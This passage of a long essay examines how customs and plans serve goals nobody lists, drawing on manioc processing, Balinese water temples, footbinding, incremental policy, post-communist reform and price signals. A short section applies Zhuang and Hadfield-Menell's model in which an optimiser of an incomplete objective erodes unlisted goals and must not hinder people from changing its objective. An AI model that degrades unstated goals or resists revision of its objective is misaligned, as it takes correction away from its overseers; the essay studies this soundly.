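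Even traditional builders can only fix the faults they notice. A leaking roof is obvious the first night it rains, but some faults take twenty years to show.

### A poison nobody could taste

Bitter manioc is a starchy root that releases cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove or reduce the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but it would leave enough cyanide to cause goitre and nerve damage years later.

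Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides that the purpose of processing cassava is to remove its bitterness, and drops the steps that seem unnecessary. The food tastes fine and she has more time for her children. When her family falls ill years later, nobody connects the illness with the steps she dropped. Henrich calls such procedures causally opaque, meaning that people can't easily work out what each step does.

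He thinks the introduction of manioc to Africa was a test of this. Portuguese traders took the crop to West Africa in the early seventeenth century, but not the methods of processing it. It became a staple, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa. Some African groups have developed effective processing methods, but these methods are spreading slowly.

If nobody could see the link, families who processed the roots thoroughly may simply have raised more healthy children and taught them the method, but it would have spread very slowly. If 1 percent of families start with a safe method, children learn only from their parents, and these families raise 5 percent more surviving children than others, the ratio of safe to unsafe families grows by 5 percent each generation. The safe method then takes 94 generations, or more than 2,300 years, to reach half the population.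 In the 16 or so generations since the Portuguese brought the crop to Africa, it would have spread from 1 percent of families to about 2 percent. On these invented figures, Africa's slow progress is unsurprising. It also seems likely that Amazonian families noticed something along the way, since a method spreads much faster when people copy visibly healthier neighbours.

Other customs seem to protect people who give the wrong reason for following them. Pregnant women in Fiji do not eat shark, which contains chemicals that can cause birth defects. When anthropologists pressed the women, they eventually said that eating it would give their babies shark skin.

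The Kantu of Borneo choose where to plant by watching birds. Henrich, drawing on the geographer Michael Dove, argues that this effectively scatters their plots at random. Without this custom, farmers would crowd into the spots that did well last year, or plant where it had just flooded because they think another flood there is less likely. This case is more convincing than most because the custom varies with the need for it. Bird augury is common where farmers would gain by scattering their plots, and missing or less developed among foragers and among farmers in northern Borneo who irrigate.

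### Was the short cut a mistake?

The blogger Benjamin Hoffman's *Reason isn't magic* disputes the lesson of the manioc story. He points out that nobody in it was trying to reason carefully. The Portuguese and Africans were ordinary people getting by, and Henrich compares perhaps a day's thought with centuries of trial and error. Reason also does especially badly in cases like this one, because the harm is slow and hard to trace. A fair comparison would count the deaths people have prevented by thinking about a problem, and the traditions that made things worse.

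His best point is that Africans may have made a reasonable trade-off. Manioc grows where other crops fail, so it probably saved many people from starving. Processing it also takes a lot of time. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on it, or about 1,460 hours a year if that means four of sixteen waking hours. African outbreaks of konzo, a leg paralysis caused by cyanide from manioc, support this point. They have tended to occur during droughts and wars, when hungry families who knew how to soak the roots cut the soaking short.

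Families who had never seen the full process of preparing manioc could not weigh the work it took against a danger they did not know about. The case shows that a planner cannot always learn what a custom protects by asking the people who follow it, though it does not show that tradition is wiser than reason. A Tukanoan cook might honestly reply that she is removing the bitter taste.

### The wheel experiment

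In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tried to reproduce this kind of improvement in a laboratory in Lille. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a one-metre track, and students tried to make it faster by moving a weight along each spoke. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries and saw the settings and speeds of the previous student's last two. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

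The wheels' average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The physical maximum was about 154. But the average score on the prediction test was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth, so the students' understanding did not improve along with the wheels.

In another 14 chains, the students also passed on a written theory. Speeds rose at about the same rate, but the theories changed what people tried. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and where the wheel's centre of mass lies. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 32 got one that covered only one of these factors. They understood that factor better than students without a theory, and the other factor worse. Similarly, Bond and colleagues had found that four sample goals seemed to narrow the goals students listed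 for themselves.

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed because it offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common would lose marks. The team rebuilt the wheel and wrote new tests without that option, and *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that understanding did rise along with speed.

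Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the experiment with 90 participants in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Wheel speed rose again. Scores on the prediction test rose only slightly and were unrelated to speed, but the written theories improved over the first four generations, and people who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants practise building wheels but are tested on comparing them.

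Outside the laboratory, partial understanding seems to be normal. Researchers who interviewed bow-makers among the Hadza, hunters in Tanzania, found that they understood only some of the mechanics of their bows. The anthropologist Robert Boyd, who also worked on the Lille experiment, concluded that complex technology can evolve "with only partial causal understanding", according to GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*. Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the Lille study, says in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that learners do not tinker at random.

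The wheel experiment is also a poor model of hidden goals, because every student knew that the goal was speed and saw the wheel's speed on a screen after each try. It tests whether people can reach a stated goal without knowing how, while the manioc case concerns a goal that people may not know they are serving. Not knowing the goal matters when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without its reasons can carry on successfully while the situation stays the same, but will often need the reasons to adapt it.

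### The water temples of Bali

Balinese farmers grow rice on flooded terraces, fed by canals that many villages share. Farmers who draw water from the same source belong to an association called a subak. If neighbouring subaks all plant at once, their fields lie bare together after the harvest, which starves the rats and insects. But then they all need water in the same weeks, and there may not be enough. They do best when the subaks in each group plant together and the groups take turns. For centuries, farmers agreed on these schedules at water temples, where they also made offerings to the goddess of the crater lake.

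In the early 1970s, the Indonesian government introduced high-yield rice and urged farmers to plant as often as they could. Its stated goal was more rice, and it thought of the temples as places of worship. Within a few years, officials reported confusion over water and outbreaks of pests.

The anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer (1993) built a computer model of 172 subaks along two rivers. Each simulated subak began with a random planting schedule and no plan for the river, and each year it copied its most successful neighbour. After about ten simulated years, the subaks had formed clusters that planted together and looked much like the real temple groups, and harvests had improved.

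The model shows that copying could have produced the temple schedules, but not that it did. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich (1999) objected that it leaves out kings, colonial officials and taxes, which also shaped Balinese irrigation. The government had left pest control out of its account of what the temples did, but the farmers who met there knew about it and discussed pests and water openly. So Bali is good evidence that planners can overlook what a custom does, but weaker evidence that customs can serve purposes nobody intended.

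### Customs that feel natural

Customs might also last for a reason that has little to do with solving local problems. *Institutions and Human Nature* (Boyer, 2021), which republishes an article Boyer wrote with Michael Bang Petersen, argues that people adopt institutions most readily when these match intuitions that evolved long ago, for example about mating, fairness and cheating.

Marriage is one of Boyer and Petersen's main examples. In most societies it combines sex, care of children and economic sharing, and it begins with a public event. Economists can explain why some rule about couples would be useful, because it reduces uncertainty, but not why such different societies arrived at such similar rules. If Boyer and Petersen are right, people need little teaching about marriage because they already expect most of it.

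Institutions that clash with intuition take constant effort to maintain and tend to drift back towards more intuitive forms. In the twentieth century, criminal justice systems in many countries moved from punishing offenders towards helping them. Public pressure later reversed much of this, and politicians often made clear they were trying to placate the public rather than reduce crime. Boyer and Petersen also cite experiments in which people looked after a shared resource better under rules that came out of their own discussions than under rules imposed from outside, even when the imposed rules were the best possible.

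Customs that solve local problems should vary with local conditions, as bird augury does, while customs that match evolved intuitions should look alike in very different places. Each explanation could be true of some customs, since nobody has an evolved intuition about soaking manioc. The second explanation is risky because one can suppose an intuition behind any institution that lasts. Boyer and Petersen reduce this risk by citing separate evidence, such as young children's judgements of fairness.

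An intuitive custom is a sign that people want something a reformer's list of goals may omit, such as seeing wrongdoers punished. But the custom may not be good for them. Boyer and Petersen stress that institutions can feel natural but suit a modern mass society badly, because human intuitions evolved in much smaller groups.

### Footbinding

A custom lasts as long as enough people copy it, even if it hurts them. For centuries, Chinese families broke and bound young girls' feet to keep them small, though the pain was obvious to everybody. The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) explained why footbinding lasted by comparing it to a convention such as driving on one side of the road.

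On his account, footbinding began among the elite and spread as poorer families tried to marry their daughters into richer ones. Once almost every family did it, a girl with natural feet would struggle to find a husband, so a family could not easily stop alone, even if every family in the village would have preferred to end the practice. Qing emperors banned footbinding in the seventeenth century, with little effect.

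Reformers succeeded in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries with a different method. As well as campaigning against footbinding, they founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Much of their success came from the second promise, because it guaranteed husbands for the daughters. The societies needed only enough member families for their children to marry one another, so they did not have to persuade the whole country. In one rural county south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 percent to almost none between 1889 and 1919.

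The pledges were probably not the only cause of footbinding's decline. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates (2017), who drew on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women, argue that footbinding kept young girls sitting still to spin and weave, and that it declined when factory cloth made this work worthless. On their account, the custom served an economic goal well, one that families rarely mentioned, but it harmed the girls.

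Christopher Alexander's account depends on people being able to fix the problems they feel, and footbinding did not meet that condition. An igloo builder who feels the cold can fix the wall himself. A girl of seven felt the pain of footbinding but had no say in it. By the time she had a say, her own feet were past repair and her daughter's marriage was at stake.

### Stuck on a low hill

Footbinding also shows what happens when people can only improve things in small steps. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus uses the kind of landscape that J. McKenzie Alexander borrowed from Sewall Wright, with better societies on higher ground. An ideal can guide reform only if the landscape lies somewhere between two extremes. If it were one smooth hill, nobody would need an ideal, because any improvement would lead towards the top. If it were completely jagged,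 an ideal would be no use, because knowing about one society would reveal nothing about the next.

Reformers know most about societies close to their own and little about distant ones. Sometimes a nearby change that they are fairly sure would improve their society would also move it further from their ideal. They must then choose between that improvement and an ideal they may be wrong about. Gaus doubts that anyone can justify giving up the improvement to pursue the ideal, a position close to Popper's.

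In gradual cultural change, nobody compares all the options and chooses one. People copy whatever does slightly better and stop when every small change makes things worse. Sweden, for example, drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right, and no driver could have improved matters by switching alone. About 83 percent of voters rejected switching in a 1955 referendum, but the government later switched the whole country in one night.

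Gaus's partial answer is diversity. People with different ideas about what matters see different landscapes, so a group that thinks it has reached a peak may learn from another group that sees a way up. But Gaus admits that people who differ this much may also disagree about which way is up. Sweden did not have this problem because everyone could agree on what counted as a crash.

### When customs drift

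Robin Hanson, who argued that institutions hide their real motives, now worries that cultural evolution has stopped working. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and later writing, he argues that evolution keeps a society's norms healthy only if there are many different cultures, unsuccessful ones tend to shrink or change, surroundings do not change too fast, and people do not alter their norms too often for unrelated reasons. He thinks all of these conditions have weakened. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into nations and increasingly into one global elite culture, while famine and conquest destroy far fewer cultures than they used to.

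He makes an exception for practices that vary within a society, such as business methods, because there are many firms and those with bad methods still fail. He worries about norms that whole societies share, such as those about schooling, work and marriage. His main evidence is falling birth rates. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before. He expects small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to take over in the long run.

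Many people would call some of these changes progress. Birth rates fell partly because fewer children died and women had more choices. A norm can be bad for a population's size but good for the people who live by it. Footbinding similarly had mixed effects, since it helped families marry off their daughters but was terrible for the daughters. Hanson's argument shows that survival no longer determines which norms spread, but not that selection by survival picked better ones.

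He argues for deliberate culture trials because he thinks there is too little cultural variety. Groups of people could adopt different norms on purpose and see how they get on. The history of Israeli kibbutzim, which are voluntary communal settlements, suggests that this can work. In many of them, children slept in communal children's houses rather than with their parents, because the founders wanted to free women from housework and raise children as equals. Parents came to want their children at home at night, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had given the practice up. The trial revealed a goal the founders had underrated, and families could leave while it was going on.

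One objection is that observers would have to wait about fifty years, until a culture's children had children of their own, to find out whether it raises people who can sustain it. Another is that those children would not have agreed to take part. Letting members leave easily may also soon make the groups alike again, but making it hard to leave would trap people in bad trials.

The hardest problem is deciding which trials have succeeded. A culture that binds its daughters' feet could pass a test of population growth. If the organisers use a longer list of outcomes instead, they will forget to include some. Letting people move between the groups would be a better test, because families take hidden goals into account when they decide where to live.

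### Gradual change and one-step redesign compared

| | Gradual change | One-step redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually generations, but faster when people can see which neighbours do better | Often a few years, plus a long period of repairs |
| Reversibility | Good while some people still follow the old custom, and poor once everyone who knew it has died | Poor if the builders demolished the old arrangement, better if they built on empty land |
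| Who notices errors | The people who live with them, if the harm is quick and easy to trace | Officials for stated goals, residents for the rest |
| Which goals survive | Those that people feel and can act on, and whatever helps a custom spread | Those on the list, and those that residents still have room to pursue |

Gradual change looks best for goals that are small, local and felt every day, such as keeping an igloo at a comfortable temperature. It does badly when the person who suffers has no power to change anything, or when everybody must change at once. One-step redesign can be good in those cases. For example, the Swedish government changed one rule that everybody had to follow together and left nearly everything else alone.

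The speeds of planned and gradual change are harder to compare than they seem. Villagisation in Tanzania took about three years, while a custom like thorough manioc processing may take thousands of years to spread. But a fast plan's value still depends on which goals its planners listed, and customs can also change quickly. Footbinding had lasted for centuries, but it ended in a generation once families had a way to stop together.

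People can also combine planned changes with practices that developed gradually. After the pest outbreaks, many Balinese farmers went back to planting on the temples' schedules but kept the government's new rice.

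## Plans that are revised as results come in

The Balinese farmers who went back to the temple schedules but kept the new rice were revising the government's plan after it had gone wrong. A planner could plan for such revisions by writing a short list of goals, watching what happens and then changing the list. If the list changes often enough, a planner who can name only two or three goals at a time might still serve thirty.

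### Changing the list in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this idea in the second half of their paper. They keep the model in which optimising a fixed list of goals drives every unlisted goal to its minimum, but they let a person check the state of the world at regular intervals. The person can then stop the optimiser, keep its objective or give it a new one.

The imaginary housing authority starts again from (2, 2, 6, 6), a total of 16. Its brief includes the condition and number of the flats (A and B) but not relatives nearby or street life (C and D).

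The planner revises the brief according to each goal's sensitivity, which is its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, or roughly how much good one more unit of resources spent on that goal does. At each review, the planner names the J most sensitive goals, where J is the most that a brief can hold. The estate's brief holds two, and the goals with the lowest scores are the most sensitive, so the planner names the two lowest-scoring goals.

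Suppose J goals are strictly more sensitive than all the others in the current state. By Theorem 3, if the planner lists those goals and the optimiser wastes nothing, any small enough change that improves the listed goals also improves true utility. To see why, take the estate at (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83), where the authority has used up its spare resources. A unit of resources adds about 0.125 to true utility in the flats and 0.086 in the street, so moving one unit from the street to the flats gains about 0.04. This gain grows in proportion to the size of the move. But the move also changes the sensitivities, and ignoring this change creates an error that grows with the square of the move's size. Small moves are therefore safe and large ones may not be, but the theorem does not specify how small a move must be.

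Under Proposition 4, a series of these small moves improves things at every step if the optimiser's speed multiplied by the time between reviews is small enough. For example, the authority might raise A and B by half a point a year each, using spare resources first and then taking equally from C and D.

| Year | State (A, B, C, D) | Stated goals, A + B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
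| 4 | (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83) | 8 | 19.66 |
| 6 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.48 |
| 10 | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |

If nobody changes the brief, the estate's total ends at 14.14. A planner who reviews the brief every year finds all four sensitivities equal in year 6 and stops there, with the total at its maximum of 20. A planner who reviews it every four years is right to leave it unchanged in year 4, but by year 8 the total has started to fall. A planner who reviews it only after ten years finds that the whole gain has been lost.

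The planner who revises every four years could easily miss the decline. Total satisfaction falls by less than 1 percent between years 4 and 8, so a survey of it would show almost no change. The problem is much easier to see in the sensitivities, because by year 8 a unit of resources would do 1.6 times as much good in the street as in the flats.

In the model, even the planner who returns after ten years can repair the damage by naming C and D and letting the authority climb back to 20. A point of street life is as easy to restore as it was to give up, which is probably the model's least realistic feature when we apply it to a neighbourhood.

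### Holding everything else still

Planners can also avoid the damage without reviews by forbidding the optimiser to change anything that is not on the list. Proposition 2 shows that if the unlisted goals stay exactly where they are, every gain on the list is a real gain. The housing authority would spend its 20 spare units on the flats and stop at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), with a total of 19.48.

That is most of the possible improvement, but only because the estate had spare resources. If it started from (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83), the same rule would stop the authority from doing anything useful, since every improvement to the flats takes something from relatives or the street. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also admit that it is hard to keep an optimiser from affecting a large and unknown set of things. Conservation areas are a similar attempt to protect streets, but they mostly cover how buildings look,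 so a candy store can close even if its shopfront is preserved.

Reviews cannot guarantee a gain if the optimiser might behave as badly as possible. By Proposition 3, the most the planner can then guarantee is zero gain, by switching the optimiser off at once. The optimiser might raise a listed goal slightly while destroying an unlisted one so fast that any wait before the first review is too long. Theorem 3 therefore requires that the optimiser waste nothing, so that whatever it takes from unlisted goals goes into listed ones. An authority that clears the old streets before it has built any flats breaks this requirement.

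Naming the most sensitive goals guarantees improvement, but it may not reach the best state. Suppose the authority takes everything it needs from relatives and nothing from the street. It reaches (4.62, 4.62, 4.62, 6), a total of 19.86. Three goals are now tied, so no two are strictly the most sensitive and Theorem 3 no longer applies.

Proposition 5 overcomes this by combining reviews with holding some goals fixed. The planner names the most and least sensitive goals, keeps the others fixed, and repeats. In this case the authority equalises A and D at 5.35, then B and A at 5, then C and D at 5, and reaches 20. However, the planner must name the goal whose partial loss would matter least to people, which is awkward to announce to residents.

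### What the reviewer has to notice

In all these results, the planner sees the whole state of the world, knows how much everything in it matters, and is limited only by how many goals fit into the brief. This fits an official whose form has room for five goals, but not the business students who forgot half of their own goals or a Tukanoan cook who thinks she is washing out a bitter taste.

We can extend the model to forgotten goals if people remember a goal once it begins to suffer, but the result then depends on how soon the loss becomes visible. If changes in the estate's street life took three years to become visible, the planner who reviews the brief every year would stop in year 9 at about (6.5, 6.5, 2.78, 2.78), with a total of 18.57 instead of 20. If the loss took twenty years to show, like the nerve damage from badly processed manioc, yearly reviews would not help.

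Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the optimiser must not hinder the person's ability to change its objective. They are writing about AI systems, but housing departments face a milder form of this problem whenever the office that runs a scheme also reports on its progress.

### Muddling through

The political scientist Charles Lindblom had recommended something close to this sixty years earlier, without the mathematics. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), he imagines an official responsible for policy on inflation. The official could list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, decide how much of one is worth how much of another, and then rate every conceivable policy, including the abolition of prices. Alternatively, the official could aim mainly to keep prices level, bear a few other goals in mind, ignore the rest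 for now and compare a handful of policies.

Lindblom thought that most officials in practice compare only policies that differ a little from the present one, and that they are right to, because nobody can carry out a full inquiry. They choose a policy and see what happens. They expect it to succeed only partly, so they expect to keep repeating the process.

He also thought that people work out what they value while choosing. His example is an official who has to move tenants out of condemned tenements. The official wants to empty the buildings promptly, find people decent homes, avoid trouble in the districts that receive them and use persuasion where possible. Ranking these goals in the abstract is hopeless. But if two policies differ only in that one is faster and the other finds better homes, the official only has to decide whether the better homes are worth the delay. The official is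 then comparing sensitivities without ever having written down a list of goals.

Staying close to present policy also gives hidden goals some protection, because a small change leaves most unlisted things roughly as they were. This works like a loose version of Proposition 2. But Lindblom conceded that the method neglects important outcomes, alternatives and values. He relied on repeating the process to correct this, and on other people to speak up for whatever an official had ignored.

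Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that changing policy in small steps encouraged inertia. He argued that small steps are good enough only if present policies are already broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them change much. Foot-binding in nineteenth-century China supports his argument, since an official who considered only slight changes might have recommended looser bandages instead of ending the practice.

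Lindblom answered the charge that incremental change is slow in 1979, arguing that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy faster than a rare big one. But small changes can still lead to a policy that no further small change improves, even though a very different policy would be better. Bendor (2015) finds in *Incrementalism* that the school of thought no longer exists as a distinct approach to policy, although its components, such as searching near the present solution and adapting repeatedly, are flourishing in computer science and operations research. Programs that search in this way often get past such sticking points by restarting from a random point, which a government cannot do.

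### What it is worth to be able to go back

Reviews only help if the planner can act on them, and undoing a reform usually causes losses. Economists studied this problem after 1989, when governments across Eastern Europe had to decide how fast to replace their planned economies. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models a government that chooses the speed and order of its reforms without knowing how they will turn out for the country as a whole or for particular people. It can introduce everything at once, or start with one part and learn from the result before deciding on the rest.

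An invented example shows the value of learning from results. A town wants to move its street market into a new hall and build on the old square. If shoppers like the hall, the town gains 100. If they don't, perhaps because half of them came to the old market mainly to meet each other on the steps, the town can restore the square, at a total loss of 60. The chance of success is 50 percent, so moving everything at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20.

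Alternatively, the town can move a third of the stalls into a rented hall for a year. The trial costs 5, and undoing it costs another 10. If it goes well, the town completes the move and gains 95. If it goes badly, the town loses 15. The gradual plan is worth 0.5 × 95 − 0.5 × 15 = 40, and it does better because the town can stop before it has spent much. Economists call this option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information.

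| Chance that shoppers like the hall | Everything at once | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | −20 | 12.5 |
| 50 percent | 20 | 40 |
| 90 percent | 84 | 84 |
| 95 percent | 92 | 89.5 |

A town that is more than 90 percent sure should skip the trial. In the 25 percent row, the trial makes it sensible to attempt a plan that would be reckless to carry out all at once. Dewatripont and Roland similarly conclude that gradual packages may be easier to start.

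When some goals are hidden, the doubtful figure is the 60 for the cost of going back. It should include the stallholders who retired early and the shoppers who got used to driving to a supermarket, but a council that hasn't realised why people came to the square will not think to count them. The council will probably underestimate this cost and so move too fast. A year may also be too short. Shoppers would soon complain about a draughty hall, but the town might need five years to notice that its widowers had stopped going out.

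### When half a reform is worse than none

The trial helps only if a third of the market gives a fair idea of the whole. Shoppers might ignore it because they come for the full range of stalls, and the council would then abandon a plan that would have worked. On the figures above, with an even chance that the plan works, the town should move everything at once if a trial of a good plan would fail more than about 36 percent of the time.

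In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a more general result, known as the theory of the second best. If the best outcome requires several conditions and a society cannot meet one of them, then meeting the others is, in general, no longer the best choice.

Suppose a town has one brickworks. The first load of bricks each day is worth almost 20 to buyers, and each further load is worth 1 less. A load costs 4 to make and its smoke does 6 worth of damage, so the town would do best with 10 loads a day. Reaching that output would take both competition, to bring the price down, and a tax on smoke.

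| Policy | Loads a day | Benefit, ignoring smoke | Benefit, counting smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, no tax | 8 | 96 | 48 |
| Competition, no tax | 16 | 128 | 32 |
| One owner, smoke tax | 5 | 67.5 | 37.5 |
| Competition and smoke tax | 10 | 110 | 50 |

Either reform alone makes the town worse off. If clean air is a hidden goal, the council will also choose the worst policy in the table and believe it has chosen the best. The political machine Merton described may have been a case like this. Abolishing corrupt ward bosses would have been a clear improvement in a country with proper poor relief, but without that relief, poor families lost their only quick source of help.

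People sometimes read the theorem as proof that we should not get as close as we can to an unreachable ideal. Schwarz questions this reading in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. Much depends on how we measure closeness. Competition without a tax meets one more of the ideal conditions than the original monopoly does, but its output of 16 loads is much further from the ideal 10 than the monopolist's 8.

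The theorem doesn't support leaving things alone either, as Lipsey later insisted. Somebody has to work out each case, which requires knowing about the smoke.

### Fast and slow reform after communism

Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, describes two views of how the former communist countries should have changed. Supporters of the first, which he calls the Washington consensus, believed economists already knew which institutions worked. They wanted governments to introduce these all together while they had the chance and make them hard to undo, partly by quickly creating private owners who would defend them. Roland prefers the second view, that nobody knew how such large changes would turn out, so governments should experiment and stay able to reverse what failed. He admits the comparison may look biased, since he describes the Washington consensus as it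 stood ten years earlier and its rival with a decade of hindsight.

Making reforms deliberately irreversible is the worrying part for hidden goals, because it protects good and bad reforms equally well from their opponents.

There is a strong case for making some reforms quickly, though. Van Wijnbergen (1991), in *Should Price Reform Proceed Gradually or in a "Big Bang?"*, argues that if a government frees prices slowly, people who expect sugar to cost more next month will hoard it now. The shops empty, and voters conclude that the reform has failed when it has barely begun. The early results are misleading, and the change works best all at once, like Sweden's switch to driving on the right.

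Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, studied whole reform programmes in 25 countries, using an index of reform that runs from 1 to a little over 4. They estimated that raising the index by half a point cut economic growth by about 6 percentage points that year and then added about 1.7 points a year, so the gains made up for the initial loss in roughly four years. Undoing half a point of reform cut growth by about 2 points in the same year if the index stood at 2, and by about 6 if it stood at 3. In their simulations, even a fairly small chance of a later reversal made gradual reform the better choice.

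The estimate of the immediate cost is imprecise. Merlevede and Schoors also chose a formula in which reversals cost more the further reform has gone, so that pattern did not come from the data alone. They measured success by economic growth, which every government had already listed as a goal. Life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, and researchers still dispute how much rapid privatisation contributed.

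The Cato Institute, a think tank that campaigns for free markets, reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that after 25 years the rapid reformers had better institutions than the gradual ones and had done less social harm, as measured by the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. But many of the rapid reformers, such as Poland and Estonia, were close to rich Western markets and could soon expect to join the European Union. Cato argues more convincingly that no post-communist country built its institutions before freeing its markets, so nobody knows how well that approach would have worked.

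Economists also disagree about whether early success keeps a gradual reform going. Roland thinks a government should begin with the popular parts. If the parts depend on each other, voters who like the early results cannot keep them without further reform, so they will accept an unpopular next step. That may be good politics, but it uses the early steps to build support for continuing, while the option value of gradual reform comes from being willing to stop.

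Willems (2012) explains, in a chapter of *Essays on optimal experimentation* based on work with van Wijnbergen, why good news about a reform can turn voters against it. Suppose everyone knows that 68 people in 100 will gain from a reform, but not who they are. The government reforms one industry after another, and the first 40 people affected all gain. Only 28 of the remaining 60 will gain, so each of them now has a 47 percent chance. These 60 are a majority, and they vote to stop the reform.

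Willems offers this as an explanation for cases like Slovakia, whose government lost the 2006 election even though growth was 6.3 percent and unemployment had fallen from about 20 percent to 10.6 percent in four years. China's reforms kept their support, he suggests, because China reformed region by region. Each region has its own winners and losers, so a boom on the coast doesn't use up the winners inland.

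The model shows that this could happen, but Slovak voters may simply have disliked the government's cuts to welfare benefits. A planner who loses a vote like this learns very little, because the voters may fear something that will never happen or may lack something that the growth figures leave out.

### A plan without a destination

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes aiming for a society that is good at choosing where to go next. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain, would change society too fast and too much for people to muddle through. He calls this intermediate goal viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. More exactly, its expected value must be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible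 outcome. He compares a society pursuing viatopia to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will help.

MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks a final state and aims for it, and with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which he identifies with Popper's piecemeal engineering. The match is not exact, because Popper allowed his engineers ideals for society as a whole. MacAskill thinks that solving problems one at a time gives no way to rank several enormous ones that arrive together, and so no way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

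His provisional list for a viatopia includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, helping people to reflect on their values, and letting better arguments win out over time.

This is still a list of stated goals. The day after MacAskill posted it, a reader named David Mathers pointed out that it didn't mention concentration of power or wealth. Another commenter, Wei Dai, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so the list leaves out who should judge.

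Mathers also asked why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. The teenager analogy doesn't answer this well. We know that education keeps options open because millions of teenagers have been educated and grown up, but no society has yet lived through the change that MacAskill describes. Popper made the same objection to large plans, that nobody has the relevant experience. But an omission from a stopping place should be easier to correct than an omission from a final state, provided that people can still revise the list when they get there.

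Keeping options open can also conflict with things people value. If the housing authority left its 20 spare units unspent in case something better came along, the estate's total would stay at 16 instead of rising to 19.48. People also value some things because they close options off, such as a marriage or a promise never to build on a graveyard. A planner who tried to maximise the number of possible futures would treat the graveyard as land available for building.

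The idea is safer as a limit than as a goal to maximise. A council could refuse to do anything irreversible without a very good reason, and otherwise carry out its plans. MacAskill's definition allows this, since it doesn't require as many open futures as possible. But even a limit creates problems for the people who live under it. A baker with a stall in the rented hall can't sensibly buy a new oven until the council decides whether the market is staying.

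## Markets, votes, complaints and exit as ways of reporting unlisted goals

A council willing to revise its plan still has to find out what is wrong with it. Unlike the all-seeing planner in the housing estate model, real planners depend on feedback channels, which are ways for people affected by a plan to report a problem and cause a change. Residents can spend their money elsewhere, move away, complain, vote or talk to a reporter, all without having seen the plan's list of goals.

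| Channel | Who can use it | What a signal contains | Speed | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Anyone with money, in proportion to what they spend | How much buyers will pay, without reasons | Often days | Buyers and sellers, who lose money if they don't |
| Leaving | Anyone who can afford to go and has somewhere to go | A falling number | Months or years | Managers whose income depends on numbers |
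| Complaint | Anyone with the time and confidence, if it is safe | Reasons, in people's own words | Days, if somebody listens | Nobody, unless something forces them |
| Votes | Adult citizens | A choice between a few candidates | Every few years | Politicians who could lose |
| The press | Whoever reporters talk to | A story | Days | Politicians whose voters read it |

### Prices

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all the knowledge an economy depends on, because so much of it concerns particular places and moments. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out such details because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality.

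Hayek's main example is tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin gets scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers use less of it, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then get more expensive, so their users economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust, though hardly any of them know why tin became scarcer.

Prices can also serve hidden goals, because buyers don't have to explain themselves. Someone can buy an expensive watch to impress colleagues without admitting it. Soviet planners had no measure of a sofa's comfort, but a shopper can sit on it, and the managers of a factory that depends on sales soon learn which sofas nobody wants.

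But people can only pay for things that somebody can charge for. An East Harlem grocer charged for milk and sweets, but watched the street for free. Suppose the grocer can afford a rent of 900 dollars a month and a laundry offers 1,000. Forty families would each pay 10 dollars a month to have the grocer there, and this extra 400 makes the shop worth 1,300 to the neighbourhood. The landlord still lets to the laundry, because nobody has offered the 400. The families could pool their money, but each would prefer the others to pay, and most have probably never thought of the grocer as looking after their children.

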